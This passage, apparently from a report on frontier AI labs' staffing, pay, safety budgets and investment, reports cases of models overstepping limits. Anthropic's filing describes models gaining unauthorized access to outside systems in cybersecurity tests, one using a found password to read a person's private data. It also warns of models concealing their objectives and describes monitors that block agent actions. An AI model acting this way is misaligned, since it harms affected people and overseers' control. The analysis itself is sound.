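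The choice of data affects forecasts even more than current totals. In the market research data, OpenAI's headcount grows by a factor of 2.0 a year and would reach about 26,000 in July 2027. The press reports give a growth factor of 1.7 and about 7,400 employees in 2027, which is the market research figure for 2025. Dates add to the uncertainty because some estimates give only a year. Heninger and Kidd found that moving these estimates within the year could change a growth rate by 0.4.

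Estimates of Anthropic's headcount can be checked against its prospectus. Heninger and Kidd estimated 2,300 employees in September 2025, growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. That implies about 5,500 a year later, within 5% of the 5,300 in the prospectus. The press reports implied that headcount would triple each year and reach 14,000 in 2027. If that forecast refers to July, it implies about 6,100 employees at the end of September 2026, 16% more than the prospectus reports. Market research was therefore fairly accurate for Anthropic, but the two kinds of source had already been converging there, and the result is little evidence of their accuracy for OpenAI.

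| Lab | Employees | Date | Growth per year | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 5,300 | September 2026 | 2.3 times | Prospectus, compared with a 2025 estimate |
| OpenAI | About 7,400 | September 2025 | 2.0 times | Mostly market research |
| OpenAI | About half as many | September 2025 | 1.7 times | Press reports |
| Google DeepMind | About 6,700 | September 2025 | 1.4 times | Earlier estimates and press reports |

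Heninger and Kidd found too little data to estimate a trend for Meta's AI division, xAI or DeepSeek. The latest estimate for each was below those for the three labs in the table.

Comparable counts of researchers alone are much harder to find. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic give many researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff", and one person may move between research and product work within a year. The accounting category of research and development is also broader than research. MiniMax's prospectus lists 385 employees in September 2025, about 74% of them in research and development, but that category can include the engineers who build its apps.

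Author lists give a closer count of the people behind a model, but even a list as long as Gemini's doesn't show who worked on the project full time and who helped for a week. Labs also publish fewer papers with such lists than they used to, so the lists are becoming less useful for tracking growth.

### Staff costs

Payroll is easier to measure than the number of researchers, at least for companies that have filed a prospectus. The first two rows use Epoch AI's breakdown of the Chinese companies' prospectuses. The third uses Anthropic's accounts and the pay total in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026).

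| Company and period | Staff cost | Total expenses | Staff share | Compute per dollar of staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $48 million | $314 million | 15% | $3.80 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $72 million | $312 million | 23% | $2.70 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $1.7 billion | About $17.6 billion | 10% | $5.80 |

Anthropic's 10% is well below the 29–49% that Cottier and colleagues estimated for four older models. The gap is partly due to their estimates excluding the cost of serving users, but it also suggests that spending on computing has grown much faster than payroll.

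Anthropic still spends heavily on each employee. Its $1.7 billion works out to $106,920 per employee per month, or almost $1.3 million a year. Kabir's monthly figure divides the quarter's cost by the number of employees at the end of the quarter. If Anthropic's headcount grew at a steady 2.3 times a year, its average staff during the quarter was closer to 4,800, and the monthly cost per employee was about $118,000. MiniMax's payroll comes to only about $166,000 a year per employee.

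### Pay in shares

Most of Anthropic employees' wealth comes from the company's shares. The final prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares that option holders can buy and 1.03 billion tied to restricted stock units, which are promises to give employees free shares, usually after they have stayed for a set time. At the offering price of $83, these shares would together be worth $232.5 billion, or about $44 million per employee.

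That average overstates what employees would get, because holders of options have to pay for their shares. An option to buy at $20 is worth $63 when the share trades at $83, but the $232.5 billion is calculated using the full $83. Employees don't have to buy the shares they get from restricted stock units, which alone come to about $85 billion, or $16 million per employee. Some of the awards may belong to former staff, and the total excludes shares that employees already own.

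The wealth is also unevenly spread. At least 400 early hires will be worth $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and up to another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 earnings.

The $44 million figure doesn't mean that Anthropic decided to pay each employee that much. Accountants normally value a share award on the day the company grants it and spread that cost over the years the employee has to stay. If Anthropic granted a stock unit when its shares were worth $10, accountants record $10 of pay, even though the employee ends up with $83. The other $73 reflects the rise in what investors think the company is worth and isn't evidence of what Anthropic thought the employee was worth.

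OpenAI also pays heavily in shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that its stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee for the year. Because that average covers all employees, it is a poor guide to what OpenAI would pay a particular researcher.

### The hiring contest of 2025

In 2025 Meta tried to catch up with the leading labs by hiring their researchers. Its best-documented payment was about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead its new AI lab. Some of the price was probably for Wang and a few colleagues, but outsiders cannot tell how much, since Meta also got a large stake in a working business.

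Offers to individuals are much harder to confirm. In June 2025 Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. He was in a position to hear about such offers, but was also trying to keep those employees. Lucas Beyer, one of three OpenAI researchers who moved to Meta that month, denied that they had received such bonuses. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that only a small number of senior people had received offers of that size, and that the terms were more complicated than a signing bonus. Meta therefore did make some very large offers, but it was not offering $100 million in cash to every good researcher.

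The billion-dollar offers are less well confirmed. The Wall Street Journal reported one of up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, but Meta disputed the description. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta in September 2026, one year after joining for a package "reportedly worth more than $1 billion". Even if that figure is accurate, Meta probably did not pay all of it. If a contract spread $1 billion evenly over five years, for example, someone who left after one year would receive $200 million. Packages also often depend on the share price or on performance, so the reported figure may be the most the researcher could have earned.

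### What a very high offer shows

Very high pay can make sense even if a lab has fairly modest expectations for AI. If half of OpenAI's planned $50 billion of compute spending in 2026 goes to R&D, a researcher who makes that computing 1% more productive saves the company $250 million a year, so the company would come out well ahead even after paying that person $100 million. But it is hard to know in advance who will find such an improvement, and rivals may copy it within months.

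The offer also depends on who else is bidding. A lab that values a researcher at $500 million only has to pay a little more than the next-best offer, which might be $20 million if no other lab is interested. So a very high salary is good evidence that at least two employers wanted the same person, but a modest salary doesn't show that the person's work has little value.

Rivalry can push an offer above what the researcher contributes. Suppose a researcher would add $200 million to the profits of either of two labs. If the researcher moves from one to the other, the first lab loses that $200 million, plus another $150 million because its stronger rival takes some of its customers. The first lab would then pay up to $350 million to keep the researcher. Adding up such offers across the industry would exaggerate the value of the research, because part of each offer is paid to avoid losing customers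 to a rival.

Rising share prices also increase offers. A researcher who would forfeit $30 million of unvested stock by leaving will usually want at least that much from a new employer, before any increase in pay. After Anthropic's share offering, much of a $50 million offer to one of its employees may only replace stock the employee would forfeit.

Some researchers turn down larger offers. They may expect their current shares to rise, or prefer their current colleagues, research or lab's approach to safety. In these cases, money is a poor measure of what either side thinks is at stake.

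### Revenue per employee

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated annual revenue per employee at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Nvidia's annual report implies $5.1 million.

Both lab figures are approximate. Epoch AI had more recent data on revenue than on staff, so it assumed hiring had continued at the average pace of the previous six months. Anthropic's later filings support the rough size of its figure, since its third-quarter revenue works out to about $12.8 million a year for each of 5,300 employees. OpenAI's figure is less certain, because Epoch AI's headcounts come from company disclosures and press reports. If the market research firms are right and OpenAI has twice as many employees, it earns only about $3.3 million per employee, less than Nvidia.

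Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was 12 times that of a year earlier, while its staff was about 2.3 times as large, so revenue per employee rose about fivefold. Epoch AI suggests that AI tools may be making the labs' employees more productive, which may explain part of the increase. But it would be surprising if the tools had made the average employee five times as productive in one year, and customers' demand for the models could explain most of the increase.

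Another explanation is that labs sell computing, which they can do with few employees of their own. The people who make the chips and run most of the data centers work for other companies. Subtracting Anthropic's compute bill from its third-quarter revenue leaves $7.1 billion, or about $5.4 million a year per employee. That is still remarkable, especially since the compute bill includes research that serves no current customer. But more than half of the $12.8 million in annual revenue per employee goes to suppliers.

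### When AI agents do part of the research

Headcount was always a rough measure of research effort, and it is getting worse because AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now do some of the work. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

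A 46% success rate saves less than 46% of a researcher's time. Suppose a team has 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, or 300 hours of work. The team gives them all to agents, spends half an hour checking each result, and redoes the 54 failures by hand. The work now takes 50 + 162 = 212 hours, a saving of 29%. At March's success rate it would have taken 281 hours, a saving of 6%. If such tasks fill half of the team's week, October's agents let it do as much as a team about 17% larger could do without them.

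The checking time is invented, and OpenAI's staff presumably choose tasks they expect agents to handle, so the example gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect. It also leaves out experiments that nobody would have had time to run without agents. OpenAI also tracks the number of experiments and the lines of code changed, but neither is a reliable measure of progress, because agents can produce a lot of unnecessary code and more experiments need more chips.

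The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year, a little under half of Anthropic's average cost per employee, which is the nearest comparison based on a filing. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices to use its own models, so its cash cost is lower. But if it is short of chips and could have sold the same computing to customers, the list price is a reasonable estimate of the revenue it gave up.

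For now, this is a small part of OpenAI's computing. If it had 1,000 researchers who each used the median amount, their agents would cost $600 million a year at list prices, about 1% of its planned compute spending for 2026. The true total also depends on the heaviest users, who could raise the average well above the median.

That share is growing quickly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in the research department, measured by the amount of text the AI produced, rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, doubling about every five weeks. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found a similar recent pace in the list-price value of researchers' use. This pace cannot last long, because six more months of monthly doubling would take the median researcher's use from $2,400 to about $154,000 a day, while OpenAI's total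 compute spending is growing only about threefold a year.

Agents also change how research effort appears in a lab's accounts. A researcher's salary is a staff cost, but running an agent that does the same work is a compute cost. A lab could stop hiring, give each researcher more agents and get more research done, while an outsider looking only at headcount or payroll would think its effort had stalled. Counting every agent as another researcher would overstate the effort, because people still have to choose the experiments and catch the agents' mistakes. OpenAI still describes humans as "central to AI development".

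## Safety budgets, safety staff and warnings to investors

A lab's spending on preventing harm should in principle indicate how much danger it perceives. Labs disclose little of this spending, and they decide for themselves what counts as part of it. Analysts therefore also count safety staff and look at what companies and their employees say about the danger.

### The share of computing that goes to safety

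The best current figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI took about 12%. Anthropic released these numbers to give outsiders a better view of the pace of AI development, as it explains in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. No other frontier lab seems to have published comparable figures.

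Converting the 6% into dollars requires another guess. Epoch AI estimated that R&D made up about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) estimates that at least 73% of one frontier lab's compute spending in 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. These shares of the third quarter's $9.9 billion imply that safety work used $355 million to $430 million of computing, or about $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion a year. The annual figure is only a rough estimate because it relies on one week in July.

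*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less computing than training frontier models, so safety's share of computing does not measure the company's total safety effort. The claim is convenient for a lab, but it is also plausible, because a researcher can spend weeks designing a test for deception that takes a few hours to run.

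Six percent is low by the standards outsiders have proposed. Gan, an economist, models a lab that initially puts 5% of its total compute into safety and 50% into capability research, which makes safety about 9% of R&D. In 2024 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that at least one-third of AI R&D spending should go to safety and ethical use.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never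 received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, so that it owed the team 20. If its capacity then tripled every year, roughly the rate at which its compute spending has grown, it would have 2,700 units by July 2026, and the 20 units would be 0.7% of them. (The real share could be higher, since "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received.)

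OpenAI never published figures that outsiders could use to check the pledge. Such a promise is easy to make and can help with recruiting, so it is weak evidence of how much danger OpenAI perceived in 2023. Anthropic's 6% figure at least measures something that had already happened, although Anthropic produced the figure itself.

### Work that serves both purposes

Much of what labs call safety work would make sense even for a company that had no fear of catastrophe. Anthropic, for example, runs an oversight system that checks the actions of AI agents before they happen. IT之家 reports that it covered more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. A second system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 reach a human reviewer. These systems might catch a model trying to escape human control, but they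 might also catch one about to delete a database by mistake, which any business would pay to prevent.

Security also serves both safety and commercial purposes. Protecting a model's parameters from theft keeps criminals from running it without safeguards, and it protects an asset that was very expensive to build. Training models to follow instructions serves both purposes too. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can also advance capabilities.

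A lab can truthfully report very different safety shares, depending on what it counts as safety. Suppose that out of 100 units of R&D compute, 2 go to safety research with no commercial use, 4 to monitoring and security, and 14 to training models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The safety share is 2% if the lab counts only the first category, 6% if it adds the second, and 20% if it counts all three.

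The most useful figure for judging how much danger a lab perceives would be the amount it spends on safety beyond what it would spend for commercial reasons alone. No lab publishes this figure, and a lab might struggle to calculate its own.

### Counting safety researchers

Staff counts have the same problem of definition. In March 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) gave a rough estimate of safety staffing at the leading labs. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the estimate was about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Neither the counting method nor the definition of a safety role is public, so the count could include anyone from an alignment researcher to a content moderator.

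The average also hides large differences between labs. Mentat mentions reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. OpenAI's share is uncertain because estimates of its total headcount in late 2025 ranged from about 4,000 to 7,400, so 200 people would be between 2.7% and 5% of its staff.

Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources* gives a wider count of about 1,100 full-time equivalents worldwide in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, such as policy research and advocacy. The person who made the count searched for organizations focused on AI safety, with help from an AI research tool, and estimated each one's staff from its website. These estimates err in both directions. A researcher at one technical center said it had about 18 relevant staff rather than 10, while someone at a policy center thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed people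 worked on the risks in question.

The wider count is especially unreliable for the labs. It lists 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, compared with the roughly 200 safety staff reported a few months later. The two numbers almost certainly cover different jobs, since OpenAI is not known to have hired 185 safety researchers in half a year. *Safety Research & Resources* cites an estimate by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, counting researchers at labs and universities.

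Publications are easier to count than staff. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to judge from titles which of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers were about safety. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, the opposite of what the companies' reputations suggest. But the count missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which are on a separate site. A more basic objection, raised in the comments, is that labs publish safety work fairly freely but keep most of their work on improving frontier models secret, so safety's share of a lab's publications is a poor guide to its share of the lab's work.

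### How far a spending ratio can move

People who argue that the world neglects AI safety often quote a ratio of capability spending to safety spending. Longterm Wiki gives the most striking version, 10,000 to 1, but this is inconsistent with the estimate beside it of $150 million to $400 million a year for safety. Even the low end of that estimate would imply $1.5 trillion a year in capability spending, while worldwide capital expenditure on AI is only now approaching $1 trillion a year.

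The ratio of safety spending to capability spending depends on how each is defined. A narrow definition of safety spending includes only charitable funding, which *Field Building Analysis* puts at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. *Safety Spending at Scale* uses a broader definition and estimates $700 million to $1.25 billion, compared with more than $100 billion of investment in capabilities. The other common measure of capability spending is all capital expenditure on AI.

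| Safety spending | Against $100 billion | Against $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable funding, about $120 million | 830 to 1 | 8,300 to 1 |
| Broad estimate, about $1 billion | 100 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |

Dividing the widest measure of capability spending by the narrowest measure of safety spending gives a ratio close to the popular figure of 10,000 to 1. The two measures are poorly matched, because the safety measure leaves out everything labs spend on safety, while the capability measure includes data centers used to show advertisements. They also come from different years. Within Anthropic's R&D compute, the ratio of capability to safety is about 16 to 1, less than 1/500 of the highest figure in the table.

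All of these sources are weak, and the broad estimate already looks too low. Anthropic's safety computing alone would exceed it if the July share held all year, even before counting staff. If the 373 people in Olson's count cost as much as the average Anthropic employee, almost $1.3 million a year, their employers spend about $480 million on them, four times the charitable funding. Safety spending is much smaller than capability spending under every definition here, but anyone who quotes a single ratio should say what it includes.

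### How much would be worth spending

A low ratio is not proof of neglect, because the right amount might be low too. The economist Charles Jones tackled this in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Jones imagines a planner who can spend part of society's income on lowering the chance that AI kills everyone. In its simplest form, the planner chooses spending per person, x, to make this sum as large as possible:

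u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)] × V

Here y is income per person, and u is the well-being people get from whatever they have left to consume. The chance of catastrophe, δ(x), falls as spending rises, and V is the value of surviving to enjoy the future. The planner should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by lowering the risk as it would have done as consumption. At that point:

share of income to spend = effectiveness × remaining risk × (value of a life ÷ income)

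Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of a life is about $10 million in the United States, estimated from what people accept in exchange for small risks, such as higher wages for dangerous jobs.

Over ten years, an average American's share of GDP is roughly $900,000, so a life is worth about 11 times income over that period. If the remaining risk is 1% and 1% more spending lowers it by 0.1%, the planner should spend 0.1 × 0.01 × 11, or about 1.1% of income. If spending is five times as effective, the planner should spend about 5.6%.

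Jones tried a wide range of assumptions and concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, which would be around $300 billion a year for the United States. This conclusion, which *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also cites, does not depend on caring about future generations. Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

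*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a higher figure with a similar planner, who would give up at least 10% of consumption every year even at the low risk that the AI researcher Yann LeCun assumes. The model supposes that advanced AI would raise growth to 30% a year, so there is a great deal to lose. The 10% is also for removing the risk completely, which no available measure can do.

Jones's result is most likely to fail if safety spending is less effective than it assumes. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $9,000 per person, which is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of death by at least 0.09 percentage points. That is a small reduction if the risk is 10%, but nobody has measured how much safety spending reduces the risk. In one of Gan's scenarios, moving compute from customers to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, far more than Jones's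 threshold requires, but the model assumes that safety research is productive and does not test whether it is. If most safety research turned out to be useless against a system smarter than its designers, or if it sped up capabilities as much as it reduced danger, the best budget could be close to zero even at a high risk. The best budget could also be close to zero if the risk were very low.

The value of a life is also hard to apply to large risks, because it is estimated from the small risks people accept, such as one in ten thousand. Applying that value to a 10% risk implies that each person would pay $1 million to avoid it, which is more than most people have. This matters less for a 1% risk spread over a decade.

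A lab may believe the risk is high and still spend far less than Jones's planner would, because the planner takes everyone's life into account while the lab's managers answer to shareholders.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The prospectus describes misaligned models, whose goals differ from what their developers intended. Such a model could cause large-scale harm without anyone directing it.

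One of the more specific warnings is that a misaligned model could undermine Anthropic's work to detect misalignment, because Claude writes a large share of the company's code and does some of its safety research. Models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic expects that this may reduce its ability to measure alignment.

Anthropic also disclosed four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to other parties' real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator and read a person's private information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

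Anthropic warns that a catastrophic incident may be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may lack the expertise as well as the money, and that Anthropic thinks extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position.

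Mowshowitz thinks all this understates the danger. He also objects that the filing presents alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding like a normal company, and that it plays down how much it would be willing to sacrifice for safety.

The usual reply is that risk factors are a legal routine. American law requires them of every company that sells shares to the public (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They are meant to describe what makes an investment risky and to protect the company from lawsuits, according to *Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?* (Ervine, 2026), a securities-law blog post published months before the filing. Ervine searched other companies' filings and found mild language about AI's "broad effects on society",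 always presented as a source of reputational harm. The State of AI, a small news site, predicted that Anthropic's lawyers would translate extinction into business terms in the same way. They largely did, and in the passages Ortutay quotes, safety failures matter because they "could adversely affect our business".

If the reply is right, readers can't infer from the filing how likely Anthropic's managers think a catastrophe is. Their lawyers would want much the same warning whether the managers privately put the risk at 0.1% or 20%, because several employees had already discussed extinction in public and a shareholder could quote them in court. The bland tone that bothers Mowshowitz is no better a guide, because lawyers tend to write blandly whatever the subject.

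Mills reports 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But the quantum-computing company Quantinuum, whose products are not expected to cause a global catastrophe, used 50,400. Much of Anthropic's list covers routine matters such as keeping key staff.

The reported break-ins are better evidence than the general warnings because they are specific events that investigators could check and that Anthropic would not have wanted. They show that Anthropic's models had already acted outside the limits the company intended, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

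Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains instead that the filing covers AI's risks to shareholders but leaves out its risks to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". Harm to outsiders belongs in a prospectus only if it might hurt the company through a lawsuit, a new regulation or lost customers, so a prospectus is the wrong place to look for it.

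Share prices don't show how likely investors think extinction is. The investors interviewed for Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) were more worried about a costly software failure than about extinction, which is hard to hedge. This is rational even for someone who takes extinction seriously. Suppose there is a 10% chance that everyone dies. Every share and bond would be worthless if that happened, so an investor choosing between them can ignore the possibility. The success of Anthropic's share sale is therefore very weak evidence that buyers thought the danger was small.

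### What employees say and do

Employees know more than investors, and some have warned publicly about the risks. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* quotes the charge that the labs are "gambling with our lives". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, speaking in a personal capacity, though he judged current models to be low-risk. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that his colleague Samuel Marks, also speaking in a personal capacity, said developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction" and continue partly because of commercial pressure.

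Some people dismissed these statements as publicity. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, answers that many AI researchers have been writing about the danger since the mid-2000s. That was long before anyone was selling chatbots or promoting shares, so the fear is probably sincere, though it could still be wrong. Fortune (2026) faulted Coxon for offering too little detail and evidence for others to judge the claim.

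A resignation is stronger evidence of belief than a statement because it can cost the employee a lot of money. Someone who left Anthropic two months before its share sale would normally have given up any unvested stock. But the people who resign are the most worried ones, and about 5,300 employees stayed at Anthropic. Some of them presumably think the risk is small, while others, like Hubinger, think it is large and that they can do more about it from inside. The number of departures doesn't show how many of those who stayed hold each view.

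Hubinger's figure of 10% over a decade is compatible with Anthropic's lower official assessments, because those cover today's models and models could become far more capable over the decade. In August 2026, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", partly because of the cybersecurity incidents, as Webull reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. None of these estimates comes from a calculation that others could repeat, so they are good evidence of what insiders believe but much weaker evidence of the actual risk.

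At OpenAI, the disputes were more about how the company behaves. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports) describes how David Robinson, who had led the writing of the company's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

On October 9, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that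 the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. Both accounts could be true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real safety concern. Even if the researchers are entirely right, the episode is evidence of how OpenAI handles internal criticism, and only indirectly of how dangerous its managers think AI is. The three said they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. If so, silence from OpenAI's remaining safety staff is now weaker evidence that they have no concerns.

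### Little danger, or danger to other people

Low safety spending may not mean that labs see little danger, since their leaders have said otherwise. Amodei's range starts at 10%, and Elon Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 20%, yet xAI reportedly had two or three people working on safety. These executives may not believe their own estimates, although for Anthropic, at least, that is hard to reconcile with its founders' long record of worrying about AI's dangers.

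The other reading is that most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an accident that causes $10 trillion of damage, and that a lab worth $2 trillion could prevent it by spending $50 billion. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the spending is worthwhile for society. But shareholders can lose at most the $2 trillion their company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $20 billion. A lab that cared only about its shareholders would not spend the $50 billion. Insurance could correct this if premiums rose with the danger, but Anthropic doubts that insurers could cover such a loss.

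A lab's managers would die in an extinction too, but that changes the lab's incentives less than it seems to. If Anthropic valued each of its 5,300 employees' lives at $10 million and ignored everyone else's, removing a 10% risk of extinction would be worth $5.3 billion to it, or about three and a half years of its estimated spending on safety computing. The United States has roughly 64,000 times as many people as Anthropic has employees. A lab's safety budget can therefore look reasonable to people who work there, even frightened ones, and still be tiny compared with what is at stake for everyone else.

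The second reading fits Anthropic better, though it's also possible that the company would spend more if it knew of more research worth doing. For xAI, and for labs whose leaders have said little, outsiders know too little to choose between the readings. Budgets alone can't show which is right. Stronger evidence would be a sacrifice that only fear explains, such as holding back a finished model for a year despite customer demand. Anthropic has called for a lawful, verifiable way for the whole industry to pace its releases, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will not slow down on its own.

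## Spending as evidence of expected rewards

Safety budgets are a poor guide to how much danger labs see. Total spending seems to be a better guide to how much labs and their backers hope to gain, since companies rarely spend hundreds of billions of dollars without expecting a return. People who argue this way usually assume that investors are risking their own money and know more about AI than the public does. They conclude that investors must expect AI to become extremely capable.

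Both assumptions are partly true, but the conclusion wouldn't follow even if they were entirely true.

### Whose money it is

Alphabet's spending has outgrown its cash flow, and *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) projects that the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle will exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. The paper's March draft cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside capital will cover more than half of the roughly $2.9 trillion needed to expand these companies' computing from 2025 to 2028.

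Much of the outside money is debt. Meta sold 80% of its Hyperion data center project, and the resulting joint venture borrowed $27 billion against assets of about $30 billion, according to 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The owners' money covers only about a tenth of the project. Lenders bear most of the possible loss, although Meta risks more than its share of that tenth because every four years it must either renew its lease or pay out on a guarantee of the site's value.

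A lender makes a different bet from a shareholder. Suppose a lender can earn 4% on government debt, or 8.5% from a lab that might go bankrupt and repay nothing. Over one year, lending to the lab pays better on average if the chance of bankruptcy is below about 4%. The lender earns the same 8.5% whether the lab becomes modestly profitable or its models replace half the world's office workers. A willingness to lend is therefore evidence that the lender expects the lab to survive, but very little evidence of how capable the lender thinks AI will become.

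Shareholders gain if AI turns out to be extraordinary, but often a fund manager investing other people's savings decides to buy the shares. Fund managers and company executives risk their jobs and bonuses, which are usually worth much less than the sums they control.

### How much investors know

People inside a lab can test its models before release, while outside investors mostly know what the lab tells them and what they can learn from customers.

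Some investors have judged well so far. They arranged much of the debt for Anthropic's chip racks and data centers in early 2026, before its revenue rose sharply. According to Epoch AI, revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year when Anthropic announced the program, and the annual rate had passed $47 billion by May 2026. The investors may have understood the business better than skeptics did, or they may have been lucky. They mainly had to judge correctly whether Anthropic could make its lease payments, and Broadcom and Google covered part of the risk.

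The professionals who financed the telecoms boom of the late 1990s were right that internet traffic would grow enormously, but wrong about how soon and about who would profit.

### The break-even sum

Suppose an investor pays C for a probability p of winning a prize worth V. The investment is worthwhile on average if:

p × V > C

Spending $100 billion for a chance at a $2 trillion prize therefore makes sense whenever the chance is above 5%. The same $100 billion fits very different beliefs:

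| Value of the prize | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $125 billion | 80% |
| $200 billion | 50% |
| $1 trillion | 10% |
| $2 trillion | 5% |
| $10 trillion | 1% |

An investor who is fairly sure that AI will be a good software business might spend $100 billion, and so might one who sees a 1% chance that AI will do most of the world's work. An outsider who sees only the spending can't tell them apart. The outsider can infer that the investor thinks the probability of success multiplied by the payoff is at least $100 billion, but can't work out either number separately.

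The chance of success needed to justify the investment depends heavily on timing. If the $2 trillion arrives after ten years and the investor wants a return of 10% a year, the chance has to be about 13% rather than 5%. The option to stop early lowers the required chance. If the investor can spend $10 billion first, learn whether the prize is within reach, and spend the other $90 billion only if it is, a chance of about 0.5% is enough, because most failures cost only $10 billion. Labs that sign long contracts they can't cancel give up part of this advantage.

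V also includes only what the investor can collect. If AI gave the world $50 trillion of benefits but competition kept prices close to costs, investors might collect very little of that. Investors who expected this would spend little, even if they also expected AI to be extremely capable.

### Working backward from investment

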